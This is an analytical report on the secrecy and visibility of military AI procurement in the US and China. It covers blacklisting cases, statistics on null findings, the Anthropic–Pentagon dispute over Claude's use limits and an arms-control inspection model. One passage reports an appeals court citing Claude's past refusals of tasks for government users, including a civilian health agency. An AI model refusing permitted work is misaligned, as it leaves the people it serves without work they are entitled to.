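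DJI, the world's largest drone maker, has had less success. When the department listed DJI again in January 2025, it gave the company a report with a section headed "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base" and blacked out every word below the heading. In August 2026 a federal appeals court rejected three of DJI's four arguments and accepted the last. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote that there was "no publicly stated rationale" for the finding and that the lower court should not have supplied its own. The lower court must now reconsider and may examine the secret version. DJI says the Chinese military neither owns nor controls it, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (2026).

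The department needs little evidence, as DJI's failed argument about state assistance shows. The Chinese government had recognised DJI as a National Enterprise Technology Center, a status that brings tax breaks and subsidies. A news article described those benefits in general terms, and the department inferred that DJI was receiving them. The court accepted the inference. It only had to decide whether a reasonable mind might accept the evidence as adequate, which is a lower standard than whether the claim is probably true.

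According to the same article, 1,636 companies and institutions had this status. DJI argued that they included Volkswagen and Nissan. The court did not have to decide whether DJI was right, but a status shared so widely can hardly distinguish military suppliers from other large manufacturers. The June 2026 list gives a more relevant reason, a direct affiliation between DJI and the paramilitary People's Armed Police, but does not describe the affiliation.

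Four days after the DJI ruling, the same court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the court held that the department should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. The court did not decide whether Hesai has military ties. The ruling may still help researchers, because the department will have to show companies more of its evidence before listing them, and some of that evidence will probably become public when they sue.

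Other victories have been just as narrow. In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted the phone maker Xiaomi an injunction in 2021 against its listing under an earlier law. A ruling Alibaba won on 26 October 2026 stopped the department from refusing to do business with companies that lobby for Alibaba, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). Neither ruling is evidence about whether the PLA uses the company's products.

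A researcher should treat the reason for a listing as the evidence and give the listing itself little extra weight. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives a reason for each company, usually in a sentence or two. A reason such as "owned by a PLA unit" would be strong evidence if documents supported it, while "indirectly affiliated with SASAC" is weak evidence of any military AI relationship. The classified part of the department's case may be stronger, but WuXi's example is a reason not to assume that it is.

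### When a search finds nothing

Neither Reuters nor Cheung and Lau reported a contract between DeepSeek and the PLA. That is reassuring only to the extent that they were likely to find one if it existed.

If 100 of 200 companies have a military relationship, the chance that any one of them has one is 50 percent before any search. In an open country, where searches find 80 percent of relationships, a researcher who checks all 200 companies will find 80 relationships and miss 20. The researcher will find nothing on 120 companies, 20 of which have a relationship, so finding nothing lowers the chance from 50 percent to about 17 percent.

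In a closed country, where searches find only 10 percent of relationships, the same work turns up 10 and misses 90. The researcher finds nothing on 190 companies, but 90 of them have a relationship. The chance that one of these companies has a relationship has fallen only from 50 percent to 47 percent, so finding nothing is almost no evidence that there is none.

In general, if a search finds nothing, the chance that a relationship exists is p(1 − v) / (1 − pv), where p is the chance before the search and v is the share of existing relationships that searches find. This formula assumes that a search never finds a relationship that does not exist. The WuXi case shows that it can, but this matters little when the search has found nothing.

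The starting probability matters as much as the search. A researcher might think it 90 percent likely that a subsidiary of a Chinese defence group does AI work for the PLA. If he searches where only 10 percent of such relationships are visible and finds nothing, the formula lowers the probability only to 89 percent, so he would be wrong to report that the company had a clean record.

More searching helps if the sources are independent. Suppose there is an even chance that a company does military work, and each search has a 10 percent chance of finding that work if it exists. About fifteen independent searches would have to find nothing to lower the probability to 17 percent. Most Chinese companies don't have fifteen independent sources on them. Three databases that copy the PLA's procurement website count as one source, and none of them will contain a contract that the PLA never posted.

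The figures of 80 and 10 percent are only illustrations. No country has a single figure, so the relevant one is how often a search would find the particular kind of relationship in dispute. A search is quite likely to find an American company's direct, unclassified contract with the Department of Defense. If the same company's model reaches a classified network through an integrator, a search could easily miss the relationship, and finding nothing would mean about as little as it does in China.

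A company's failure to answer questions is hardly informative when nobody else answers either. DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters, but neither did the Chinese defence ministry, Norinco or the universities that had filed the patents. A refusal from a company that usually answers journalists would deserve more attention.

### Correcting a count for visibility

Contract counts have the same problem. Suppose researchers find 600 military AI contracts in one country and 100 in another. If they can see 60 percent of the contracts in the first country and 10 percent in the second, each country has about 1,000, and the sixfold difference comes entirely from how much the researchers could see.

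The correction is simple, but it isn't very reliable for the closed country. The 100 visible contracts there imply a total of 500 if visibility is 20 percent and 2,000 if it is 5 percent, so the closed country could have half as many contracts as the open one or twice as many. An error of five percentage points matters much less for the open country, where 600 visible contracts imply about 920 at 65 percent visibility and about 1,090 at 55 percent. A comparison should therefore give a range for each country, and the range for the closed one will often be too wide to show which has more contracts.

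Researchers rarely have a good way to estimate visibility, but a leak can help. If a Chinese company's leaked files listed 40 military contracts and only 10 had appeared on the PLA's website, visibility for that company would be 25 percent. The KnownSec files might allow this kind of check. The result would be better than a guess, but it would not apply to every supplier, since a company that works for cyber units probably has a larger share of secret contracts than one that sells translation software.

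CSET directly compared American and Chinese military AI purchases, using records from April to November 2020. It found 300 American contracts with 249 suppliers and 119 Chinese contracts with 102. Its main finding was that the two armed forces were giving similar attention to similar uses, especially autonomous vehicles and intelligence gathering. It did not conclude that the United States was buying two and a half times as much AI.

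That caution was justified. If 60 percent of American contracts were visible, the true American total would be 500. The Chinese total would be about 1,190 if 10 percent were visible and about 300 if 40 percent were, and it would equal the American total at about 24 percent. Nobody knows the Chinese percentage well enough to choose between these estimates. CSET also warned that the pandemic had disrupted purchasing in those months and that the two countries have very different procurement systems. The records are six years old and predate the commercial language models that both armed forces have since adopted.

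The choice of definition can matter as much as secrecy. In a separate study of Chinese records from 2020, CSET counted 343 AI-related equipment contracts, nearly three times as many as in the comparison. That study included purchases by state-owned defence companies and probably used a broader definition of AI. Someone who set the 300 American contracts from the comparison against these 343 Chinese contracts would conclude that China was ahead, but the two figures don't count the same things.

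Spending figures do not solve the problem. The study of 343 contracts estimated that the PLA was likely spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and described this as a minimum. The published prices in CSET's later records total only $535.5 million for 2023 and 2024 combined. This does not show that spending fell, because the earlier figure is an estimate of all AI spending, while the later one is the sum of the prices that buyers chose to publish.

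Proportions within a country are somewhat safer to compare than totals. Universities won 14 percent of the Chinese contracts in the comparison and 3 percent of the American ones. If university contracts were as visible as other contracts in each country, that gap would be real however many contracts were missing. But companies may do more of the secret work in China, which would make universities overrepresented in what the PLA publishes.

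### Press-freedom and defence-integrity scores

International rankings seem a convenient way to estimate how visible companies' military work is in each country. The best known is the World Press Freedom Index, compiled by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. In its 2025 edition, Britain ranked 20th of 180 countries, the United States 57th, Israel 112th, Russia 171st and China 178th.

The ranking is useful for judging whether the press could report a military relationship if somebody leaked it. China scores near the bottom of the index, and an engineer there who wanted to expose an employer's work for the PLA would have almost no domestic newspaper to take it to. The ranking is a poor guide to how many official records are public. China ranks below Russia, yet the PLA posts thousands of tenders while the Russian Defence Ministry posts none. Israel ranks far below Britain, but outsiders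 learned more about what Unit 8200 did with Microsoft's cloud than about what British forces do with Palantir's software.

Transparency International's Government Defence Integrity Index is closer to the subject. It grades defence ministries from A to F on their risk of corruption, based on experts' answers about matters such as procurement, secret budgets and parliamentary oversight. The individual answers are more useful than the overall grade. For example, a researcher can look up whether a country's parliament sees secret spending, and then decide whether a lack of parliamentary questions means anything. But the index measures rules and practices across a whole ministry, so it cannot show whether officials published a particular contract. Britain received a B in the 2020 edition, but its ministry failed to publish the Palantir contract on time.

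Both indexes are worth citing because their scores can help a researcher decide how wide a range to use and where the gaps are likely to be. The scores can't be used as percentages in the calculations above, since a country that scores 15 out of 100 for press freedom does not have 15 percent visibility.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American intelligence overestimated the missile force of a closed rival, the Soviet Union. The Soviets had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, using a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In February 1960 an official intelligence estimate projected that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 long-range missiles ready to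 launch by mid-1961.

American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found hardly any missile launch sites. But the planes had covered only part of the country, so analysts could reasonably argue that the missiles were somewhere else. Finding little when visibility is low should not change an estimate very much. The analysts' mistake was in their initial estimate, which they based on how many missiles Soviet factories could build, with too little evidence of how many they were building.

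Better pictures settled the matter. The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and by September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Even that was too high, because the Soviets had only a handful. The gap favored the United States, which had several times as many missiles.

The same mistake is easy to make about military AI. China's chips, engineers and published plans show what the PLA might be able to do with commercial models, and analysts who cannot see what it has done may assume it has done all of that. But analysts can also underestimate closed rivals. In the later 1960s, American estimates of how many long-range missiles the Soviets would deploy were repeatedly too low, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in 1974. By then analysts could count existing silos in satellite images, but they still had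 to guess how many more the Soviet leadership would decide to build.

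## Judging who gains from unequal exposure

If outsiders can see much of one country's military AI and little of its rival's, the more open country may be at a disadvantage. People who think so usually make one or more of four claims: public pressure makes companies withdraw from military work or limit it, rivals learn from published records, scrutiny slows adoption, and hidden programmes escape sanctions. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others.

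### Companies that refuse

An armed force that relies on a commercial supplier can lose that supplier at a bad moment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces "operational uncertainty" when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses. He works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and backed the Department of Defense in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to one that keeps the business and wants a say in how the military uses the product. The PLA probably worries about this much less, because Chinese companies cannot easily defy the state in public and their employees cannot safely organise against a contract.

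Google's 2018 exit from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, is the best-known example of a withdrawal, and exposure clearly mattered in it. Google had become the project's main industry partner without announcing it, and its employees protested only after the work became public. The company also published principles that ruled out work on AI weapons.

The Pentagon kept the project going after it lost Google as a supplier. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), Palantir quickly took over Google's contract, and Microsoft and Amazon joined later. The project led to the Maven Smart System, which American forces have used for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and put its Gemini models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, that December. In April 2026 newspapers reported that Google had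 also agreed to classified work. The protest therefore deprived the Pentagon of Google's help for several years, but nobody has shown that Maven would have been much better with it.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The dispute with Anthropic is a harder test because the military already depended on the company's model, Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail how the dispute began.

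Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with the model, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human control. It also argued that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind.

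Both limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military was running it.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked for the right to put it to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Both had been in the department's terms from the start, before the public had heard of them, so public pressure does not explain why Anthropic kept them. The department's problem was that an American company may refuse a customer's terms, and keeping the contract secret would not have changed that.

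On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until the afternoon of 27 February to accept. If it refused, he threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply it. Judge Lin found these threats hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to national security.

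Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation, relying on two laws that let the department bar a supplier from its computer systems if the supplier might sabotage them. A day later Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

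Anthropic and the Department of War did not reach a deal. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, for as long as the change of supplier took. The military therefore never faced a sudden loss of Claude during its war with Iran.

#### Moving to other models

On 5 March the department told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the start of September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC story, adds that the work ran late because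 Claude was built into so many systems. It puts the delay at about two months, but judging by the dates, it seems to have been closer to five weeks. The move took a little over seven months.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the ban. OpenAI's and xAI's models went into Maven, and on 31 August they joined Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

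It is hard to tell whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had pushed for the change and would be unlikely to say otherwise. Toh and Mullins doubt that the department has found an adequate replacement, but the reports of difficulty they cite date from March, when the move had barely begun. One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, but mostly attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacks, such as the ability to build agents. A fair test would give both models the same task on the same system, and the department has not published one.

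Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whether or not the department had a dispute with Anthropic. If he is right, much of the disruption came from poor planning. A bankruptcy or a better rival product could have forced the same hurried move.

### How much of the cost came from publicity

Two courts have considered this question and reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a top-secret clearance and praised its work. The private negotiations were polite. Nobody in the department had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until newspapers were covering the dispute, and the memo justifying the designation described the company as having become "increasingly hostile"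 in the press.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, rejected this reading by two votes to one. The case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concerned the designation under the second law. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relied on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department had still given it a contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic had rejected the contract term.

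The courts also differed on the burden of proof. Judge Lin held that once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. The appeals court required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. The side with the burden of proof tends to lose when the evidence of motive is mixed.

Hegseth's threat of 24 February is mixed evidence. He made it in a private meeting two days before Amodei's public refusal, which suggests that the disagreement alone could have led to the designation. But by then the press had been covering the dispute for weeks, and Hegseth himself had said publicly that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

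It is easier to tell which consequences came from the publicity than to sort out the motives. The department would have stopped buying from Anthropic even if the quarrel had stayed private, because Hegseth's January memo required every AI contract to allow any lawful use. It would also still have had to replace Claude, though perhaps with less hurry, and Amodei had offered several times to help it change suppliers.

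Judge Lin thought the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. That explains more convincingly than the disagreement does why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for work unrelated to the military. These wider measures also threatened Anthropic with far larger losses than the end of its agreement with the department, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company feared losing "multiple billions" in revenue in 2026 alone, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about being associated with it.

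Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation has already cost it billions. In the California court record, that figure is a forecast of losses if all the measures stood. Judge Lin suspended the ones before her on 26 March, so the real loss could be well below the forecast.

The disagreement itself therefore did most of the harm to the military, while Anthropic was harmed mostly by the government's reaction to it. Publicity may have provoked that reaction, but the government chose how severe to make it.

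#### After the appeals ruling

The department may keep Claude out of its own supply chain for now, while Judge Lin's ruling still blocks the wider boycott. The appeals court's majority relied partly on Claude's past refusals of tasks for government users. The best-documented of these involved the Centers for Disease Control, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial model. The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Judge Lin, Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

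Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her distinction is also useful outside court, because an army can plan around a limit that the supplier has written into the contract but not one it has hidden in the software.

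On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

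The ruling could also leave the public knowing less. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the department. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties have warned that the decision will "threaten all defense contractors". The public learned of Anthropic's two limits only because the company fought over them publicly. A supplier that objects to a use of its model in future may quietly give in or leave.

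### What rivals learn from published records

The PLA takes foreign open sources seriously. In 1991 two Chinese specialists, Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, published a manual on collecting foreign defence technology, which estimated that open material could meet about 80 percent of the need. Elsa Kania, an American researcher, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that Chinese military thinkers had followed American plans for military AI closely and drawn on them in their own early work. Recorded Future reported in 2023 that the PLA also buys open-source intelligence from private Chinese companies, which gather material from foreign governments, defence firms, think tanks, the press and social media. The PLA should be able to sort through this material faster with its newer intelligence tools, some built on American models.

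This is strong evidence that the PLA reads what Americans publish, but weaker evidence that it gains much from records of company contracts. The manual's 80 percent figure is an estimate by two professional open-source collectors, and it covers all defence technology. Research papers and downloadable models are probably far more useful to a Chinese engineer than an award notice, and companies publish them for commercial reasons. They would be just as easy to get if the department hid every contract with OpenAI.

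The Anthropic dispute revealed some details that a rival could use. Anyone can now read that American forces relied on one company's model for classified work during a war, and roughly when Maven switched to others. While that reliance lasted, an enemy would have had good reason to attack the company's staff or computers. But Michael volunteered some of the most sensitive facts after the danger had mostly passed, and nobody has shown that an enemy acted on them.

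Knowing about a weapon is also very different from being able to build it. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that even successful spying rarely lets a country copy modern weapons, because they are so complex and much of the knowledge is in the experience of the people who make them. This may be less true of AI, since someone who steals a model's weights gets a working copy. That is a good reason to guard the weights closely, but it has little bearing on whether to publish the name of the company that trained them.

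### Whether scrutiny slows adoption

AI changes so quickly that even a short delay can do harm. Michael told reporters that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". If questions from Congress and the press held up a purchase for half a year, soldiers could be using a model well behind the leading one. Officials who expect criticism may also avoid a useful project altogether, and nobody would see the system they decided not to buy.

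The delays that have become public mostly have other causes. The department's vetting kept Anthropic waiting 18 months for its top-secret clearance. The way the department set up GenAI.mil prevents officials from building agents on it. The department's ban on Claude caused the seven-month move to other models, which took up staff time that could have gone into new systems.

Much public scrutiny also comes too late to slow anything. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained came out fourteen months after the companies signed. When senators wrote to the department and its suppliers in March 2026, the department kept moving to new models. An injunction can stop an agency more effectively, but Judge Lin's injunction left the department free to choose any supplier.

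There is little evidence that secrecy helps the PLA adopt AI faster. The PLA's tenders set short deadlines, but they do not show which systems reached a unit. People who think scrutiny slows adoption should be able to name an American system that arrived late because of it. The caution they describe is plausible, but without examples nobody can tell how much it delays adoption.

### Whether hidden programmes escape sanctions

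A Chinese firm that sells to the PLA without leaving evidence is more likely to keep its access to American chips and customers. The Russian government hides the purchases of sanctioned companies for a similar reason.

Exposure can hurt American companies too. China sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024, after the company sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio bought its batteries in China, and when the supply stopped, the company had to ration them to one per drone. Keeping the sale secret might have prevented the sanctions, although a fire service would have trouble hiding its drones.

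But a country's secrecy can get the wrong companies sanctioned. If American officials cannot see who works for the PLA, they may rely on weaker evidence, such as the shareholding that the Department of Defense misread in WuXi AppTec's case. Chinese companies with nothing to hide also have trouble clearing their names, because a denial is weak evidence when secrecy law could require it. Secrecy therefore protects some real suppliers but hurts other Chinese companies, and it could easily do China as a whole more harm than good.

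### What scrutiny can add

Defenders of openness claim that it makes a military stronger. A programme manager whose promotion depends on a system has a reason to play down its faults, while a reporter or an opposition politician has a reason to find them.

In September 2025 an internal US Army memo described a prototype battlefield network from Anduril, Palantir and other companies as "very high risk". The Army could not control who saw which data or confirm that the software was secure. The press published the memo in October, and the Army replied that it had already dealt with the problems. The Army's own staff had found the faults before the press reported them. Publicity may have made the faults harder for the Army to ignore, or it may have changed nothing.

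Microsoft's work for the Israeli army is better evidence. The company cut off some services only after The Guardian's article prompted a second review, so outsiders found something that its first internal check had missed.

Openness may also reassure allies and customers, though it is hard to find an ally that chose a supplier for this reason. A government about to connect its forces to an American targeting system would want to know how that system has performed, and it has more reason to believe a record that hostile reporters have already scrutinized. The Anthropic dispute had the opposite effect on some customers, who feared that the US government would punish them for dealing with the company. A foreign ministry that saw the president ban a major supplier on social media might also prefer to buy from a domestic company.

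A public promise can be easier to believe because other people would notice if it were broken. In July 2025 the department accepted Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons without announcing them, so it could try to remove them a few months later without explaining itself to voters or allies. Had the limits been public, it would probably have had to give reasons. However, Hegseth announced his "any lawful use" policy in January, and public criticism did not make him withdraw it.

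### Corruption and failure in the PLA

If scrutiny catches waste, scandals should last longer in armed forces that face little scrutiny. China offers some support for this. In July 2023 the PLA's Equipment Development Department, which oversees weapons purchases, asked the public for tips about corruption going back to October 2017. The Rocket Force later banned suppliers after an investigation that covered nine years. In June 2024 the Communist Party expelled two former defence ministers for bribery. One of them had run the equipment department for most of the period covered by its request for tips.

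Some of the corruption may have damaged weapons. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that American intelligence had found missiles filled with water instead of fuel, and missile silos with lids that did not open properly. Some specialists doubted the detail about water, because most of China's newer missiles burn solid fuel. The Department of Defense was more cautious in its report on China at the end of that year. It linked Rocket Force leaders to possible fraud in building silos and thought the PLA had probably repaired the silos since.

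Secrecy probably helped these schemes last. A Chinese reporter who heard about a faulty silo could not have published the story, and no independent legislator could have asked about it. The people best placed to complain were junior officers whose superiors were taking the bribes.

But open countries also have scandals that run for years. Leonard Francis, a contractor known as "Fat Leonard", bribed US Navy officers for years in return for inflated port contracts and classified ship schedules. The Navy answers to Congress and a free press, yet it was criminal investigators who caught him in 2013, after one of their colleagues had been selling him information about the case. A comparison of the two countries can also include only the scandals that became public, and the longest-running ones may still be secret in both.

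The PLA's own behaviour is better evidence than any comparison of scandals. It publishes tenders, award notices and penalties even though foreigners read them, presumably because it thinks some openness reduces fraud. Such openness matters more when the PLA is buying AI. Anyone can see that a truck does not start, but a targeting model that fails on unfamiliar terrain may look fine in every demonstration until a war begins.

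### How secrecy can speed up a race or deter a rival

Suppose China has ten units of AI-controlled drones, but American analysts can only tell that it has between five and thirty. American planners would rather waste money than lose a war, so they prepare for thirty. The American budget is public, so Chinese planners see an opponent preparing to fight three times the force they have. If China responds by adding twenty units, the highest American estimate becomes correct. Both sides have then spent far more than they would have if China had published the real number first.

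Worst-case estimates are seldom the only cause of a build-up. After satellites disproved the missile gap, the United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the Air Force and Congress wanted them. American officials also have reasons to buy AI that are unrelated to China, such as saving staff time. An official who justifies a programme by what the PLA "may" have should say how much smaller the programme would be if the PLA turned out to have less.

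Secrecy can also protect a weak country by making a rival afraid to test it. If the reports about China's silos were even partly right, the Rocket Force deterred the United States with some missiles that would not have worked. Publishing the truth would have weakened China until it had repaired them. This is probably the weaker side's best reason for secrecy, and it also applies to AI, since a PLA unit gains nothing by admitting that its drone software keeps crashing.

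The strategy can go badly wrong. Saddam Hussein got rid of most of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s but stayed vague about it, partly because he wanted Iran to think he still had them. The American government assumed he did and invaded in 2003.

Secrecy can also mislead a government about its own forces. The officers who hid the Rocket Force's faults from foreigners also hid them from Xi Jinping, who could have started a war believing that his missiles worked. According to Bloomberg, American officials thought that discovering the faults had made him less likely to consider major military action in the next few years. If they were right, secrecy had left him too confident in his forces.

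### Telling a real handicap from a convenient argument

Governments and companies can cite a real security concern to avoid embarrassment, and the same official may have both motives. These questions help separate the two motives.

- Would the harm have happened if nobody outside had known? The department would have had to replace Claude even after a private quarrel, so it cannot count that work as a cost of publicity.
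- What did the rival learn that it could not have got from satellites, spies or its own tests, and what could it do with that information?
- Can the person making the argument name a supplier that left, or a system that arrived late, because of public scrutiny? Google and Project Maven are a fair answer for suppliers, though an old one.
- Would a delay be enough? The 90-day lag on USAspending.gov hides the pace of current operations and still lets the public see what the department bought.
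- Does the secret part describe a capability, or who is responsible for it? In OpenAI's contract the government blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight". An enemy might exploit some details of how officers check the model, but could hardly exploit the title of the official who answers for its mistakes.
- Would the person accept the same argument from the other side? An American official who treats the PLA's secrecy as a sign of guilt needs a further reason to call the department's own secrecy innocent. One possible reason is that an American judge can read the secret file, but that only helps if the judge has actually read it.

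## Deciding how much inspection an agreement needs

If the United States and China each promised to keep commercial AI models out of weapons that choose their own targets, the Americans would have less public evidence than the Chinese would, and might reasonably ask to inspect Chinese bases or laboratories before signing. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a mathematical model that helps decide when inspections are necessary and when asking for them will wreck the agreement.

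Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states rarely agree to limit their weapons. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could usually save the cost of an arms race by agreeing on the settlement it would lead to. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state that keeps its promise can let its rival inspect it. Coe and Vaynman argue that states face a transparency–security trade-off, because an inspector who can confirm that a state is not cheating may also learn how to defeat it.

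### The model

One state may arm, and a rival watches it. They are in dispute over something they can divide, such as territory or influence. Each round of the game goes like this:

1. The watching state either takes costly action (war, sanctions or arming in response), which ends the game, or offers its rival a share of what they are disputing.
2. The rival decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. If it rejects the offer, the game ends in conflict.
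3. If it accepts, it decides whether to pay for an effort to arm. Success becomes known at once, because a newly armed state wants to use its strength to get better terms.
4. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the watching state may still discover it before the next round. Its chance of doing so is higher if the rival is open to monitoring. If the rival is closed, the chance is the baseline detection.

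With no agreement, the state that can arm stays closed and tries to arm, and the watching state either tolerates this or fights. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that the arming state doesn't need to hide its effort in this case, because both sides already know about it. It stays closed because letting the rival look around would help the rival in a conflict. The model therefore predicts secrecy from any state that expects conflict, so secrecy is weak evidence that a state is breaking a particular promise.

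An agreement changes the offer. The watching state gives its rival a larger share, the rival does not arm, and the larger share ends if the watching state catches it cheating. Such an agreement can hold without inspections if:

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W−V)

The symbols mean:

- δ is how much a state values the next round compared with this one. At 0.9, a gain next round is worth 90 percent of the same gain now.
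- λ is the chance that one round of effort produces the new weapon.
- τ is the baseline detection, the chance of discovering an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two sides together gain by keeping the agreement instead of letting it collapse.
- k is the cost of one round of effort.
- W is what the cheating state can expect once it has the weapon.
- V is what it can expect if the agreement collapses before it has the weapon.

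The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose. The cheat loses its reward if the weapon works, because everyone then knows it cheated, or if the effort fails and the rival finds out. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain from the weapon, minus the cost of trying.

If δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, S = 2 and W−V = 5, the right side is 0.8 and the left side is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 2, or 0.36 + 1.44τ. The two sides are equal when τ is about 0.31. If τ is 0.5, the left side is 1.08, so the rival would do worse by cheating and the watching state can trust it without inspections. If τ is 0.1, the left side is about 0.5, so the rival would do better by cheating and no agreement without inspections can hold.

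The values 0.5 and 0.1 are invented, and they do not represent countries with and without a free press. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to watch from outside, but they did not estimate τ from press freedom. Baseline detection also includes whatever spies and satellites find, so it can be much higher than what a researcher can see from public sources. It also depends on what a country has promised. An American contract with OpenAI is fairly easy to discover, but what the model does on a classified network may be as hard for Chinese analysts to detect as PLA work is for Americans.

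The speed of arming matters as much as openness. If λ doubles to 0.4 and nothing else changes, the agreement needs a τ of about 0.91, so neither country qualifies. This is a problem for promises about AI software, because an army that already has suitable drones and a downloaded model might combine them in weeks, while a battleship takes years to build. A promise is also easier to keep without inspections if breaking it brings only a small advantage. For example, Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter far more when the other side has none.

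The basic model assumes there are no false alarms, although Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number would not change the results much. It also assumes that both states know all the values in the formula and are unsure only whether the other is cheating. No real government knows its rival's λ or W, so the formula is better for identifying what a disagreement is about than for setting a figure in a treaty.

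### What inspections give away

If τ is too low, the arming state can raise it by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections did no military harm, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat and even if detection were imperfect.

Inspections can also expose a rival's military weaknesses, which changes what each side could expect from conflict. The figures in the example fit a dispute worth 10 in total, in which conflict would give the watching state 5 and its rival 3, and a newly armed rival could expect 8. Suppose inspections raise the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.6, but inspectors also learn where the rival's bases are weak. Conflict would then give the watching state 6 and its rival 2.

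An agreement with inspections has to meet two conditions. One is the same inequality as before, with the higher detection rate and the new conflict values. The required τ rises from 0.31 to about 0.43, because a watching state that could get 6 by fighting will leave its rival at most 4. A detection rate of 0.6 is still enough.

The other condition deals with a state that throws the inspectors out and arms openly:

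1 + δWₒ − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

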